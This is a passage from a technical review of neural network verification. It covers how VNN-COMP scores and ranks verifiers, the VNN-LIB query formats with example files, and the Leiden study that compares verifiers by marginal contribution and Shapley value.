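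Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. If the best tool solves every instance in a benchmark of n instances, each is worth 100/n points. In 2024, the smallest benchmark in the regular track was cGAN, which concerned generated images of a road and had 21 instances, while safeNLP, which concerned classifying sentences, had 1,080. By this formula, an instance was worth 4.76 points in cGAN and 0.093 in safeNLP, a ratio of about 51 to 1.

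Without scaling, safeNLP would have dominated the ranking, because it contained about 45 percent of the instances in the regular track. But scaling also makes the effect of an error depend on the benchmark. In 2024 a single penalty on ACAS Xu lowered Marabou's score by 8.1 points out of 100. On safeNLP, Marabou had 675 correct verdicts and 402 penalties, for a total of −53,550, which the organisers counted as 0. The correct verdicts alone would have earned 62.5 points, so each penalty lowered the score by about 0.16 points on average. Marabou still finished third in the original ranking.

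A score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. In 2024, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on the vision transformer benchmark by solving 84 of 200 instances.

Because scores are scaled to the best tool on each benchmark, that tool's presence can change the order of the tools below it. In the 2024 extended track, nnenum originally had 72.2 points and NeuralSAT 46.4. All of nnenum's points came from the image classifier VGGNET-16, on which it solved 13 instances and NeuralSAT solved 6. NeuralSAT also solved 11 vision transformer instances, which earned it only 13.1 points because α,β-CROWN had solved 84. If α,β-CROWN had not entered, the same verdicts would have put NeuralSAT ahead with 146.2 points (46.2 for VGGNET-16 and 100 for the transformers) to nnenum's 100.

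### Competitors choose the problems

The people who set VNN-COMP's benchmarks are largely its entrants. In 2024, at least seven of the 12 benchmarks in the regular track came from teams that also entered a verifier, and the entrants voted on which benchmarks belonged in that track. The four organisers also had links to entrants. Stanley Bak supervised nnenum, Taylor Johnson belonged to the NNV team, Haoze Wu belonged to the Marabou team, and Christopher Brix had helped to develop α,β-CROWN, though not for that year's benchmarks.

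In the original ranking, α,β-CROWN beat PyRAT by 199.2 points in the regular track. About 166 of those points came from three benchmarks that the α,β-CROWN team had proposed, two with image classifiers and one with networks for computer systems such as database indexes. On the other nine benchmarks together, it led by about 34 points.

This does not show that the team picked problems to suit itself. α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on all 12 benchmarks, including those proposed by other groups. The two image benchmarks use networks with millions of parameters, and PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics card. The team had also removed images that a basic version of its own method could verify. But researchers tend to find a problem interesting when their own method has just made it feasible, so a benchmark can favour its proposers even if they act in good faith.

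Brix and colleagues see it as a strength that competitors propose benchmarks. In their view, a wide range of proposals shows which tools suit specialised problems and directs research towards useful ones. Since 2022, teams have also been able to endorse benchmarks from people who do not enter a tool, which opens the competition to industry. Besides Collins Aerospace, contributors have included researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, who supplied the power grid benchmark. The organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring programs, so outsiders can recompute the ranking without any benchmark that looks biased.

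### Breadth counts for a lot

A tool gets no points for a benchmark it cannot read, so the total score measures the range of networks a tool supports as well as its ability to verify them. FastBATLLNN, from the University of California, Irvine, is an extreme case because its fast algorithm works only for one special architecture. In 2023 it solved all 32 instances of the benchmark with that architecture, on a much weaker machine than the other entrants used, but finished last of seven with 100 points.

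Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is "biased towards tools that support all benchmarks". They defend this because it encourages developers to write tools that others can easily apply to new problems, but recognise that it may also discourage newcomers. In 2022, 18 teams registered but only 11 submitted a tool. Brix and colleagues suggest that the effort of supporting so many formats and benchmarks may have been the reason. They advise new teams to start with fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and specialists to propose a benchmark of their own.

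Splitting the 2024 competition into two tracks made the regular ranking depend less on which networks each tool supports, but made the extended ranking depend on it more. Only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT appear in the results for six of the nine extended benchmarks, so rankings on those six reflect which tools support the networks more than which verify them best. For a user with one kind of network, the per-benchmark tables are more useful than either track's total score.

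### Equal cost is not equal hardware

Because the machines must cost the same to rent, Amazon's prices determine how many processors are equivalent to one graphics card. In 2021, a team that chose a graphics card gave up 40 processors and 323 GB of memory. Equal cost is a sensible rule for users, who pay for the machine and wait for the answer. It is less useful to researchers who want to know which algorithm is better, since the competition compares combinations of tool and machine. The top three teams in 2022 all chose machines with graphics cards, and the review concludes that successful tools use such hardware efficiently.

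The two machines of 2021 also put some designs at a disadvantage. ERAN needed both a strong processor and a strong graphics card, and on the machine with a graphics card, one part of the program had to wait for the other. The α,β-CROWN team complained about that machine's weak processors. Bak and colleagues suggested a wider choice of machines, and in 2022 the organisers added one with 32 processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. It cost about the same as the others, and α,β-CROWN used it in 2023 and 2024.

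A tool could do well without a graphics card. In 2024, PyRAT came second in the original ranking of the regular track on a machine with 64 processors and no graphics card. But the organisers did not run each tool on every type of machine, so the results cannot show how much of a tool's lead came from its hardware.

### Progress from year to year

To measure how fast the whole field was improving, the organisers kept a benchmark called cifar2020. It combined two CIFAR-10 networks from the first competition with a larger new one. Tools had to check local robustness around correctly classified images among the first 100 of the test set. The benchmark appeared in 2021 and 2022 but did not count towards the score.

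In 2021 the tools were much faster on cifar2020 and ACAS Xu than the year before. Bak and colleagues could not tell how much of the speedup came from better algorithms and how much from better hardware, because the 2020 teams had used their own computers.

The 2021 and 2022 results on cifar2020 are also hard to compare. α,β-CROWN solved 190 instances in 2021 and 129 in 2022, while nnenum went from 75 to 85. α,β-CROWN won overall in both years and is unlikely to have become so much worse, so the organisers probably used a different set of instances. Brix and colleagues report that few unsolved instances remained by 2022, which meant the benchmark could show little further improvement. The 2023 and 2024 competitions did not include it.

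Running old tools on new benchmarks would not solve the problem either. According to the review, developers optimise some tools heavily for one year's benchmarks, so a poor result on another year's may only reflect a lack of tuning. Keeping every old benchmark would burden participants too much, so the review proposes that the organisers choose one hard, representative benchmark each year and score it again in later competitions, perhaps with stricter limits on tuning. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists scored benchmarks for tracking progress among its ideas for the future. The organisers repeated the idea in almost the same words in 2023 and 2024.

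Several benchmarks were reused in the meantime, which allows a rough comparison between years. PyRAT ran on the same type of machine in 2023 and 2024. On the special architecture for which FastBATLLNN was built, it solved 22 of 32 instances in 2023 and all 32 in 2024. On the networks for computer systems, it went from 40 to 53 of 194. This suggests real improvement, though tuning may explain part of it.

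Random instances make even this kind of comparison uncertain. The maintenance benchmark from Collins Aerospace had 62 instances in both years, but the properties held for 35 of them in 2023 and 30 in 2024. The organisers draw new instances to keep developers from preparing for the exact test, so an unchanged tool can score differently from one year to the next.

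## VNN-LIB: a common file format for the properties to be proved

Since 2021, VNN-COMP has distributed each network as an ONNX file and each property as a VNN-LIB file. Without common files, every team has to translate the problem into its own program's format, and a small difference in translation can reverse the result. For example, the one-input network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1.5 and 1.5. The property y < 1.5 fails because x = 1.5 gives y = 1.5, but y ≤ 1.5 holds. If one team writes "less than" and another writes "at most", their verifiers will return different results, each correct for the property it was given.

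### ONNX and VNN-LIB 1.0

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open-source format for moving trained networks between machine learning libraries. It represents a network as a graph of operators. The example network needs a matrix multiplication that turns x into the pair (x, −x), a ReLU, and a second matrix multiplication that adds the two results. A verifier has to support every operator in the file. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) limited the first version of the VNN-LIB standard to 21 operators, partly to include only operators whose meaning was well understood. That version left out networks with skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers, although VNN-COMP already used such networks.

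For the properties, VNN-LIB 1.0 borrows a small part of SMT-LIB, the language of the logic solvers in the Reluplex experiments. Variables that start with X stand for the network's inputs and variables that start with Y for its outputs. Operators come before the things they apply to, so "x ≤ 1" becomes `(<= X_0 1.0)`. For the property y < 1.5 on [−1, 1], the constraints are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
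(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

The last line states the opposite of the property because a logic solver looks for values that make all the assertions true, and those values have to be a counterexample. The file therefore keeps the input range as it is and negates the condition on the output. Here no x satisfies all the assertions, so the verdict is unsat and the property holds.

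Whoever writes the file must negate the property by hand, which swaps "and" and "or". For example, an image classifier with ten classes is robust if the correct class scores higher than the first rival and the second and all the others. The condition in the file must therefore be that the first rival or the second or any other scores at least as high as the correct class.

Demarchi and colleagues did not follow the VNN-COMP convention, in which the file describes a counterexample. Their output condition describes the safe outputs instead. Their example is a cruise control network that receives the car's speed, its speed relative to the car in front and the distance between them. The acceleration it suggests must stay between −3 and 1. If a file gave that range as the output condition, a VNN-COMP verifier would search for an acceptable acceleration, probably find one immediately, and report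 sat. The competition would then count the property as violated.

### Three networks that changed to fit the format

VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed one network per property and only simple conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Some VNN-COMP contributors had properties that the format couldn't express, so they changed their networks. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the contributors' explanations for three such benchmarks.

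In the ml4acopf benchmark, a trained network predicts how to run a power grid, and the property limits how far the prediction may violate physical and operating constraints, some of which involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the contributors attached a second part to the network that calculates the violations. The trained part uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, but a verifier must also handle the sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines in the added part. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent that supports only ReLU networks, did not enter this benchmark in 2026. Among the verifiers that did, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19. These results partly measure how well each verifier handles functions that the trained network does not contain.

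LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The contributors had approximated the controller with simple linear formulas and wanted to prove that its output y stays close to them:

Ax + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + upper margin.

This condition compares the output with a value that depends on the input. To fit the format, the contributors added a skip connection that copies the input to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear formula. For the small example network, the same change would turn "y ≤ x + 0.1" into "z ≤ 0.1", where the new network outputs z = y − x. The change seems to have done little harm to the comparison, since nine verifiers solved all 60 instances in 2026.

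NN4Sys includes networks that serve as database indexes. The original design is a tree in which one network's prediction determines which network in the next stage gives the answer. Most verifiers could not handle this selection step, so the contributors trained a single larger network to replace the tree.

This third change is the most serious. In ml4acopf and LinearizeNN, the altered network still contains the original, so a proof applies to the original's behaviour. The NN4Sys replacement has different weights, so a proof about it does not show that the original tree of networks is safe. The difficulty of that proof may also be a poor guide to how hard the tree would be to verify.

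### The faults of version 1.0

No formal grammar defined which files were valid. Each team wrote its own parser to read the files, and the parsers accepted slightly different languages. The documentation of *vnnlib*, a Python parser by David Shriver, described what it supported by comparing it with an example script that Stan Bak had written for the competition. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers recommended Shriver's parser to entrants but did not require it.

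Experts disagree about what arithmetic version 1.0 of the language supported. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it could not express, but Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one.

Version 1.0 was also ambiguous about how inputs are numbered. It let users refer to a pixel either by its coordinates or by a single number. Demarchi and colleagues say that the single number follows row-major order, which counts along the first row, then the second. But their formula multiplies the column index by the number of rows, which counts down the columns. In a grid with two rows and three columns, the second entry of the first row is number 1 in row-major order but number 2 by the formula (both count from 0). A developer who followed the formula and one who followed the written description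 would apply the same constraint to different pixels.

VNN-LIB files were also very long. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a robustness property, for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes, that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

The limit of one network per property excluded several useful questions. An engineer may want to know whether a compressed network behaves like the original, or whether raising one input can ever lower the output. The second question involves only one network but requires comparing two runs. Researchers worked around the limit by merging the networks into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then cannot reuse the bounds it calculated for one copy on the other, and that nobody will run the merged file in practice.

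### VNN-LIB 2.0

Daggitt announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (December 2025), and Roy and colleagues published its theory in May 2026. A file now begins with a version number, then declares each network and the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs. The assertions follow.

The example network computes the absolute value of x, which rises with x on [0, 1] but not on [−1, 1]. After the version line, a file that tests whether the output can fall as the input rises would look like this:

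```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (>= A[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The first three assertions keep both inputs between −1 and 1, with A no larger than C. The last one requires the smaller input to give the larger output. The verdict is sat because, for example, A = −1 and C = 0 give outputs of 1 and 0. If the first bound were 0.0 instead of −1.0, the verdict would be unsat.

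The line `(equal-to f)` means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the verifier can share its calculations between them. `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact, so their proofs may not hold for the program as it runs. Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude these verifiers. Someone specifying a property can therefore write `real` to explicitly permit exact arithmetic and accept the risk, or `float32` to request a verdict about 32-bit rounded numbers.

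Version 2.0 also formally defines what a file means. A query is true if, for the given networks, some choice of inputs and the resulting outputs satisfy every assertion. Roy and colleagues checked that the definition is internally consistent using Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. The standard comes with parsers that Daggitt reports are 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. This could matter for files with thousands of lines when the time limit is only 20 seconds.

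The new version allows assertions to combine inputs and outputs, so the LinearizeNN contributors could write their condition directly. The NN4Sys contributors could in principle declare each network in the tree and describe the switch with "or". But the grammar has only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so ml4acopf would still need its sines and cosines inside the network.

### Adoption in 2026

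All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues report that verifiers could handle most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on the older ones when they encountered a feature they didn't support. The regular ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well each program supports version 2.0. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, still read only version 1.0. Agate, Shriver's new verifier, read version 2.0 with its own parser, which could not handle strict inequalities such as the last assertion in the example above.

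Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. They had 50 instances each, or 200 of the competition's 3,618. Their contributors had not yet supplied descriptions, but two of the names refer to ACAS Xu networks and to the new kinds of question (monotonicity and networks of the same structure). The table below gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples. A dash means the results contain no entry for that verifier.

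| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – | 18 + 1 | 23 + 16 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 | – | – |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 | 0 + 50 | – |
| Smart turn (multimodal) | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – | – | – |

Only six of the thirteen entrants appear in the results. Their totals vary most on adaptive cruise control, from 19 to 50, while the four verifiers listed for isomorphic ACAS Xu solved between 32 and 50. Every instance in the last two benchmarks has a counterexample, and the leading programs found them all. Solving these instances shows that a verifier can read the new format, but not that it can prove anything about two networks at once. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

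### From an engineer's requirement to a query

Conversion tools help people who don't want to write these files by hand. DNNV, which Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer published in 2021, translates a network and a property into the format of whichever verifier the user chooses. CoCoNet, a graphical program from Demarchi and colleagues, lets users build a network from blocks or import one, enter the permitted ranges in a form, and save the result as ONNX and VNN-LIB files. The PyPI package *VNN-LIB Python* reads version 2.0 and can also convert queries into the form that earlier competitions used. However, an error in a converter would give every verifier the same wrong problem, and they could then all return the same wrong answer.

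Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a good query format still leaves a gap between what engineers mean and what verifiers check. Engineers think in metres, speeds and switch positions, while a network receives rescaled numbers. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, illustrates this with a car in a crosswind. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre of the road, and its position sensor may be wrong by up to 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading p and outputs a change in velocity c. If the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step, the car stays on the road as long as

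|c + 2s − p| < 1.25 whenever s and p lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

The network receives each reading on a scale from 0 to 1, so that s = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4. Substituting these gives c + 2s − p = y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, where y₀ is the network's output. The requirement can fail in two directions, so the verifier gets two queries:

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 and 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25,

each with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Both must be unsat. Few engineers would recognise their requirement in these numbers or notice if one of them were wrong. Daggitt and colleagues therefore developed Vehicle, a language in which the user writes the readable version and a program produces the queries. CAISAR, a platform from the French research institute CEA-List, has a similar purpose.

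Some requirements do not translate exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that can only be "no" or "yes", which the network receives as 0 or 1. Writing "x = 0 or x = 1" is exact, but each such choice makes verification require much more computation, so authors usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof for the whole range also covers both real cases. But a counterexample at x = 0.97 describes a situation that can't occur, and a benchmark would still count it as a correct sat result.

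### Disagreements that remain

VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the property precisely but takes the meaning of the network from ONNX, which still has no formal definition. In 2024, a working group began writing one for a subset of ONNX, but by May 2026 it had not announced a release date. Until the definition is released, operators such as convolution remain ambiguous. ONNX also does not specify the order of additions, and that order affects the result when a computer rounds after each step.

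The adaptive cruise control results contain a disagreement of this kind. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have contradicted each of the other two on at least one instance. None of the three received a penalty, probably because of a rule for borderline cases. Under this rule, a counterexample that breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output earns full points but does not count as evidence against a verifier that answered unsat.

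## The Leiden study: 79 networks and no single best verifier

A competition ranking shows which verifier scored highest in total, but an engineer wants to know which one suits a particular network. König and colleagues at Leiden University found that the published literature was little help in making this choice. Researchers still tended to test a new verifier on a few benchmarks of their own making, and they seldom explained how they had chosen the existing verifiers they compared it with. As a result, several groups claimed the best performance without comparing their verifiers directly with one another.

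VNN-COMP had improved matters by 2022, but its tests of local robustness on image classifiers used only 17 networks. Its rankings also did not show whether two verifiers had solved the same instances.

### The design

König and colleagues collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers from public repositories. Fifty of the 79 use ReLU as their only nonlinear function. Another five add max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of a layer. The remaining 24 use tanh or sigmoid, which are smooth S-shaped functions. For each network, the group sampled 100 images and used verifiers to check local robustness around them. Their main results are for a radius of 0.012, about 3/255, and they repeated the tests at eight other radii between 0.004 and 0.04.

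The Leiden study included only complete verifiers that had finished in the top five of VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022 or that worked with the conversion tool DNNV. Where a newer program had replaced an older one, the study used the newer, so it included Marabou rather than Reluplex. Five of the eight verifiers run on ordinary processors: BaBSB (a branch-and-bound program by Bunel and colleagues), Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet. The other three use a graphics card: BaDNB (part of OVAL), MN-BaB (the successor to ERAN) and α,β-CROWN (called β-CROWN in the 2024 paper).

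All eight verifiers ran with their default settings and had one hour per instance. Each CPU verifier had one processor core and 3 GB of memory, while each GPU verifier had one graphics card with 11 GB of memory. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

The collection only partly avoids the problem that König and colleagues had identified. Sixty of the 79 networks come from the ERAN repository, so the same line of research supplied most of the networks and one of the verifiers tested. The networks are typical of those in verification papers, which is all the group assumes about them, and they may not resemble the networks that companies use.

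### What the verifiers solved and why they failed

The table shows results for the 50 ReLU networks at radius 0.012, with 2,500 instances per dataset. The third column gives the number of networks whose type the verifier does not support. The average times include each failure as the full 3,600 seconds and cover only instances that at least one verifier on the same kind of hardware solved.

| Verifier | Hardware | Unsupported networks (of 79) | MNIST solved | MNIST average time (s) | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 average time (s) |
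|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 29 | 358 | 3,241 | 307 | 2,924 |
| Marabou | CPU | 12 | 1,001 | 1,801 | 400 | 2,153 |
| Neurify | CPU | 29 | 871 | 1,964 | 915 | 235 |
| nnenum | CPU | 29 | 1,754 | 389 | 76 | 3,337 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 5 | 1,799 | 263 | 841 | 500 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 24 | 1,188 | 1,760 | 2,332 | 116 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 2,247 | 96 | 1,828 | 814 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 0 | 2,103 | 325 | 1,639 | 1,110 |

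VeriNet and α,β-CROWN led on MNIST, and Neurify and BaDNB led on CIFAR-10. No verifier came first on both datasets, even within its own hardware group.

Many of the failures were technical errors that had little to do with the difficulty of the problem. On CIFAR-10, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet each stopped with a technical error on exactly 1,400 of the 2,500 instances, and BaBSB did so on 1,472. At 100 instances per network, 1,400 is equivalent to 14 of the 25 networks. All five programs ran through DNNV, so the identical counts suggest a shared cause, perhaps in the conversion. König and colleagues concede that the standalone versions might have avoided some of these errors. On MNIST, Neurify stopped with errors on 1,000 instances, mostly because it could not read the shape of the input images. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on MNIST were also technical errors, so its low count there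 is not evidence of a weak algorithm.

Some verifiers also failed on activation functions they nominally support. MN-BaB returned an error on all 1,200 tanh instances, and Marabou solved none of the 1,200 sigmoid instances. On the MNIST networks, VeriNet solved the most, with 556 of 600 tanh instances and 581 of 600 sigmoid instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 319 and 306. On the CIFAR-10 networks, VeriNet solved no tanh or sigmoid instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 497 and 538.

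The two datasets also tested different skills. Of the MNIST instances that the GPU verifiers solved, 2,180 were proofs and 128 were counterexamples, while on CIFAR-10 there were 102 proofs and 2,262 counterexamples. A verifier could therefore do very well on CIFAR-10 while proving almost nothing. nnenum solved only 76 CIFAR-10 instances, but 26 of those were proofs, compared with 20 each for Neurify and VeriNet.

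### Marginal contribution and Shapley value

To measure how much each verifier adds to the others, König and colleagues imagined running several of them side by side on every instance and stopping when one finds an answer. Such a combination is a parallel portfolio. For a set V of verifiers, let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one of them solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of instances the portfolio would lose without it:

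MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v).

If n verifiers are added to the portfolio one at a time, the number of new instances that v brings can depend on the order. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average of this number over all n! possible orders.

If tool A solves instances 1, 2 and 3, and tool B solves 3 and 4, together they solve four. Without A, only two are solved, so A's marginal contribution is 4 − 2 = 2. Without B, three are solved, so B's is 4 − 3 = 1. The Shapley value averages what a tool adds over the two possible orders. A adds three instances if it comes first and two if it comes second, an average of 2.5. B adds two or one, an average of 1.5.

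Giving each instance one point and splitting it equally among the tools that solve it produces the same result. A gets 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 and B gets ½ + 1 = 1.5. The values always add up to the number of instances that the whole portfolio solves.

Adding a tool C that solves exactly the same instances as A reduces the marginal contributions of both to 0, because neither solves anything the other misses, while B keeps its 1. All three tools then have a Shapley value of 4/3, since A and C each get ½ + ½ + ⅓ and B gets ⅓ + 1. B would still rank last by number of solved instances, with two against three for each of the others. Marginal contribution and Shapley value therefore both depend on which other tools take part, and a Shapley value alone can't show whether a tool solves anything that the others miss.

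For the ReLU networks at radius 0.012, König and colleagues obtained these values, separately for the CPU and GPU groups:

| Verifier | MNIST marginal contribution | MNIST Shapley value | CIFAR-10 marginal contribution | CIFAR-10 Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 23 | 118 | 0 | 86 |
| Marabou | 20 | 312 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 26 | 265 | 119 | 411 |
| nnenum | 18 | 600 | 8 | 28 |
| VeriNet | 16 | 618 | 31 | 330 |
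| BaDNB | 8 | 440 | 250 | 1,066 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 966 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | 18 | 903 | 20 | 604 |

α,β-CROWN solved more MNIST instances than any other verifier, yet its marginal contribution is 0. All three GPU verifiers solved 948 of its 2,247 instances, and exactly one rival solved each of the other 1,299, so its Shapley value is 948/3 + 1,299/2, or about 966. Someone who can install only one GPU verifier for these networks should choose α,β-CROWN. Someone who already runs the other two would solve no further instances by adding it.

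On MNIST, BaBSB solved by far the fewest instances of the five CPU verifiers, but it solved 23 that none of the other four did. A ranking by total instances solved would give a user no reason to keep it.

König and colleagues mostly report each verifier's marginal contribution as a share of the sum, which can make small differences look large. MN-BaB's 69 percent share on MNIST, for example, represents 18 instances out of 26. Portfolios also brought modest gains, of 1 percent on MNIST and 5 percent on CIFAR-10 for the same total time. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, together solved 1,817 MNIST instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone in an hour. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. Choosing the wrong single verifier, for example by carrying nnenum over from MNIST to CIFAR-10, loses far more instances than a portfolio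 gains.

The verifiers' relative performance also depends on the radius. On MNIST, Marabou was well behind most CPU verifiers at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones, which a study that stopped at 0.012 would have missed. Over all nine radii, Marabou solved only 9,457 instances to VeriNet's 15,800, but its marginal contribution of 784 instances was the highest in the CPU group.

### Putting a price on a graphics card

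Equal time limits favour GPU verifiers, since an hour on a GPU costs much more than an hour on one CPU core, so König and colleagues also compared all eight programs at equal cost. They took Amazon's hourly prices for two roughly comparable machines, $0.0464 without a GPU and $2.176 with one, and divided the GPU time limit by the ratio, 46.9, which left GPU verifiers about 77 seconds per instance.

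On the ReLU networks, they lost few solved instances. α,β-CROWN fell from 2,247 to 2,245 on MNIST, and BaDNB from 2,332 to 2,217 on CIFAR-10. Apparently, most instances that these programs can solve take them no more than a minute or so. GPU verifiers were therefore often the cheapest choice despite the price of the hardware. CPU programs were still useful, since Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of the eight on the MNIST ReLU networks over all nine radii.

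König and colleagues call this comparison illustrative because the ratio depends on which two machines are compared. The Shapley values they published for it are also doubtful, so the counts of solved instances are a safer guide. With eight verifiers, nnenum gets at least an eighth of a point for each instance it solves. It solved 1,754 MNIST instances, so its Shapley value must be at least 219. That is about 9 percent even of all 2,500 instances, but the published share is 3 percent.

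### The 2022 competition, counted again

The group then applied the same measures to the results of VNN-COMP 2022, leaving out CGDTest, which was incomplete and error-prone. The competition had already used machines of about equal cost, so the group did not adjust the time limits.

On convolutional networks and networks with skip connections, α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, solved 312 instances, while Marabou solved only 122. But Marabou's marginal contribution was larger. Without it, a portfolio of all ten verifiers would have solved 36 fewer instances, compared with 15 fewer without α,β-CROWN.

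On fully connected networks, nnenum solved 411 instances and PeregriNN solved 397, but the evidence that they complement each other is weaker than König and colleagues suggest. The Shapley values of the seven CPU verifiers add up to about 434, which is the number of instances that at least one of them solved. PeregriNN can therefore have added at most about 23 instances to nnenum's total. α,β-CROWN alone solved 448, more than the seven CPU verifiers combined.

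The three GPU verifiers hardly complemented one another in the competition. α,β-CROWN had a positive marginal contribution in every category, while MN-BaB and VeriNet (which used a GPU in the competition) had none. This contradicts König and colleagues' own experiments, where BaDNB and MN-BaB each solved instances that α,β-CROWN did not. They think the results most likely differ because they tested 79 networks and the competition used only 17.

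Tuning is another possible reason, since the competitors had adapted their settings to the benchmarks. König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), reports later experiments on predicting which instances a verifier will fail to solve in time. The verifiers in those experiments complemented each other too little to make choosing between them worthwhile. König suggests this may be because their settings were tailored to the benchmarks. If so, some of the complementarity in the 2024 study comes from the default settings, and a well-tuned verifier could solve some of the instances that otherwise require another verifier.

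### Tuned by experts or used as delivered

Brix and colleagues explain that VNN-COMP allows tuning for each benchmark, and in effect for each network, so that teams can show their tools' maximum performance. Many of the most successful entrants contain several search strategies with their own parameters, and the wrong choice can slow them down badly. A test with default settings partly measures how well the developers guessed what kind of network users would want to verify. An engineer who must certify one network for an aircraft may also be willing to spend weeks on tuning, or to pay the developers to do it.

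The Leiden group defends default settings by arguing that most users run a verifier without changing them. In *Auto-Verify*, a Leiden master's thesis, Spek (2023) identified 14 adjustable parameters for α,β-CROWN, 24 for nnenum, 25 for VeriNet and 40 for OVAL-BaB. Developers had documented them poorly, and some combinations crashed the program. Users who keep the defaults may be unable to match a competition score that depends on expert settings.

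The organisers largely accept the users' complaint. Brix and colleagues suggested restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks to give developers a reason to write tools that choose their own settings. The organisers listed "the reduction of tool tuning" as an idea for the future in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* and again in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Ladner and colleagues also list it for 2026, when teams still supplied their own parameters.

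### Automatic configuration

A third option is to let a program tune each verifier. It tries many settings on a set of training instances and keeps the best, with the same budget for every verifier. In principle this would be fair to tools with poor defaults and would not require an expert.

Portfolios have worked for one family of verifiers, those that turn the problem into a mixed-integer program and pass it to a general solver. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose phase is unknown. König found that the instances differed too much for any single solver configuration to suit them all, so he built portfolios of configurations that run in parallel. According to Spek, this reduced CPU time by factors of 1.6 to 10.3.

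Spek then tried to extend the approach to the four verifiers whose parameters he had counted. He gave a search program 24 hours per benchmark to build a portfolio, in one version with default settings and in another with settings the program selected. On 2,500 MNIST instances, the default portfolio was 1.5 times as fast in total as α,β-CROWN, the best single verifier. nnenum was the fastest member on about 90 percent of the solved instances, even though α,β-CROWN did better overall.

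The configured portfolio was worse than the default one on MNIST. It also raised the share of instances that ended in an error from 13 to 24.5 percent on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and from 0 to 28 percent on the special architecture for which FastBATLLNN was built. Tuning failed partly because each trial could take so long. With a limit of five minutes per instance, 24 hours are enough for only 288 runs that time out, which is very few for a search over dozens of parameters. The results therefore show that tuning was slow and fragile in 2023, but they do not rule out better settings.

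In 2025 König proposed configuring α,β-CROWN automatically as a task for future research. The settings range from the method for computing bounds to the number of branches in a split. Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos, a co-author of the 2024 study, took up the task in "Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN". *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) cites their paper from the proceedings of the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. Kaulen, who is therefore working on an alternative to manual tuning, is also one of the organisers of VNN-COMP 2026.

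### Small images, older programs and unknown answers

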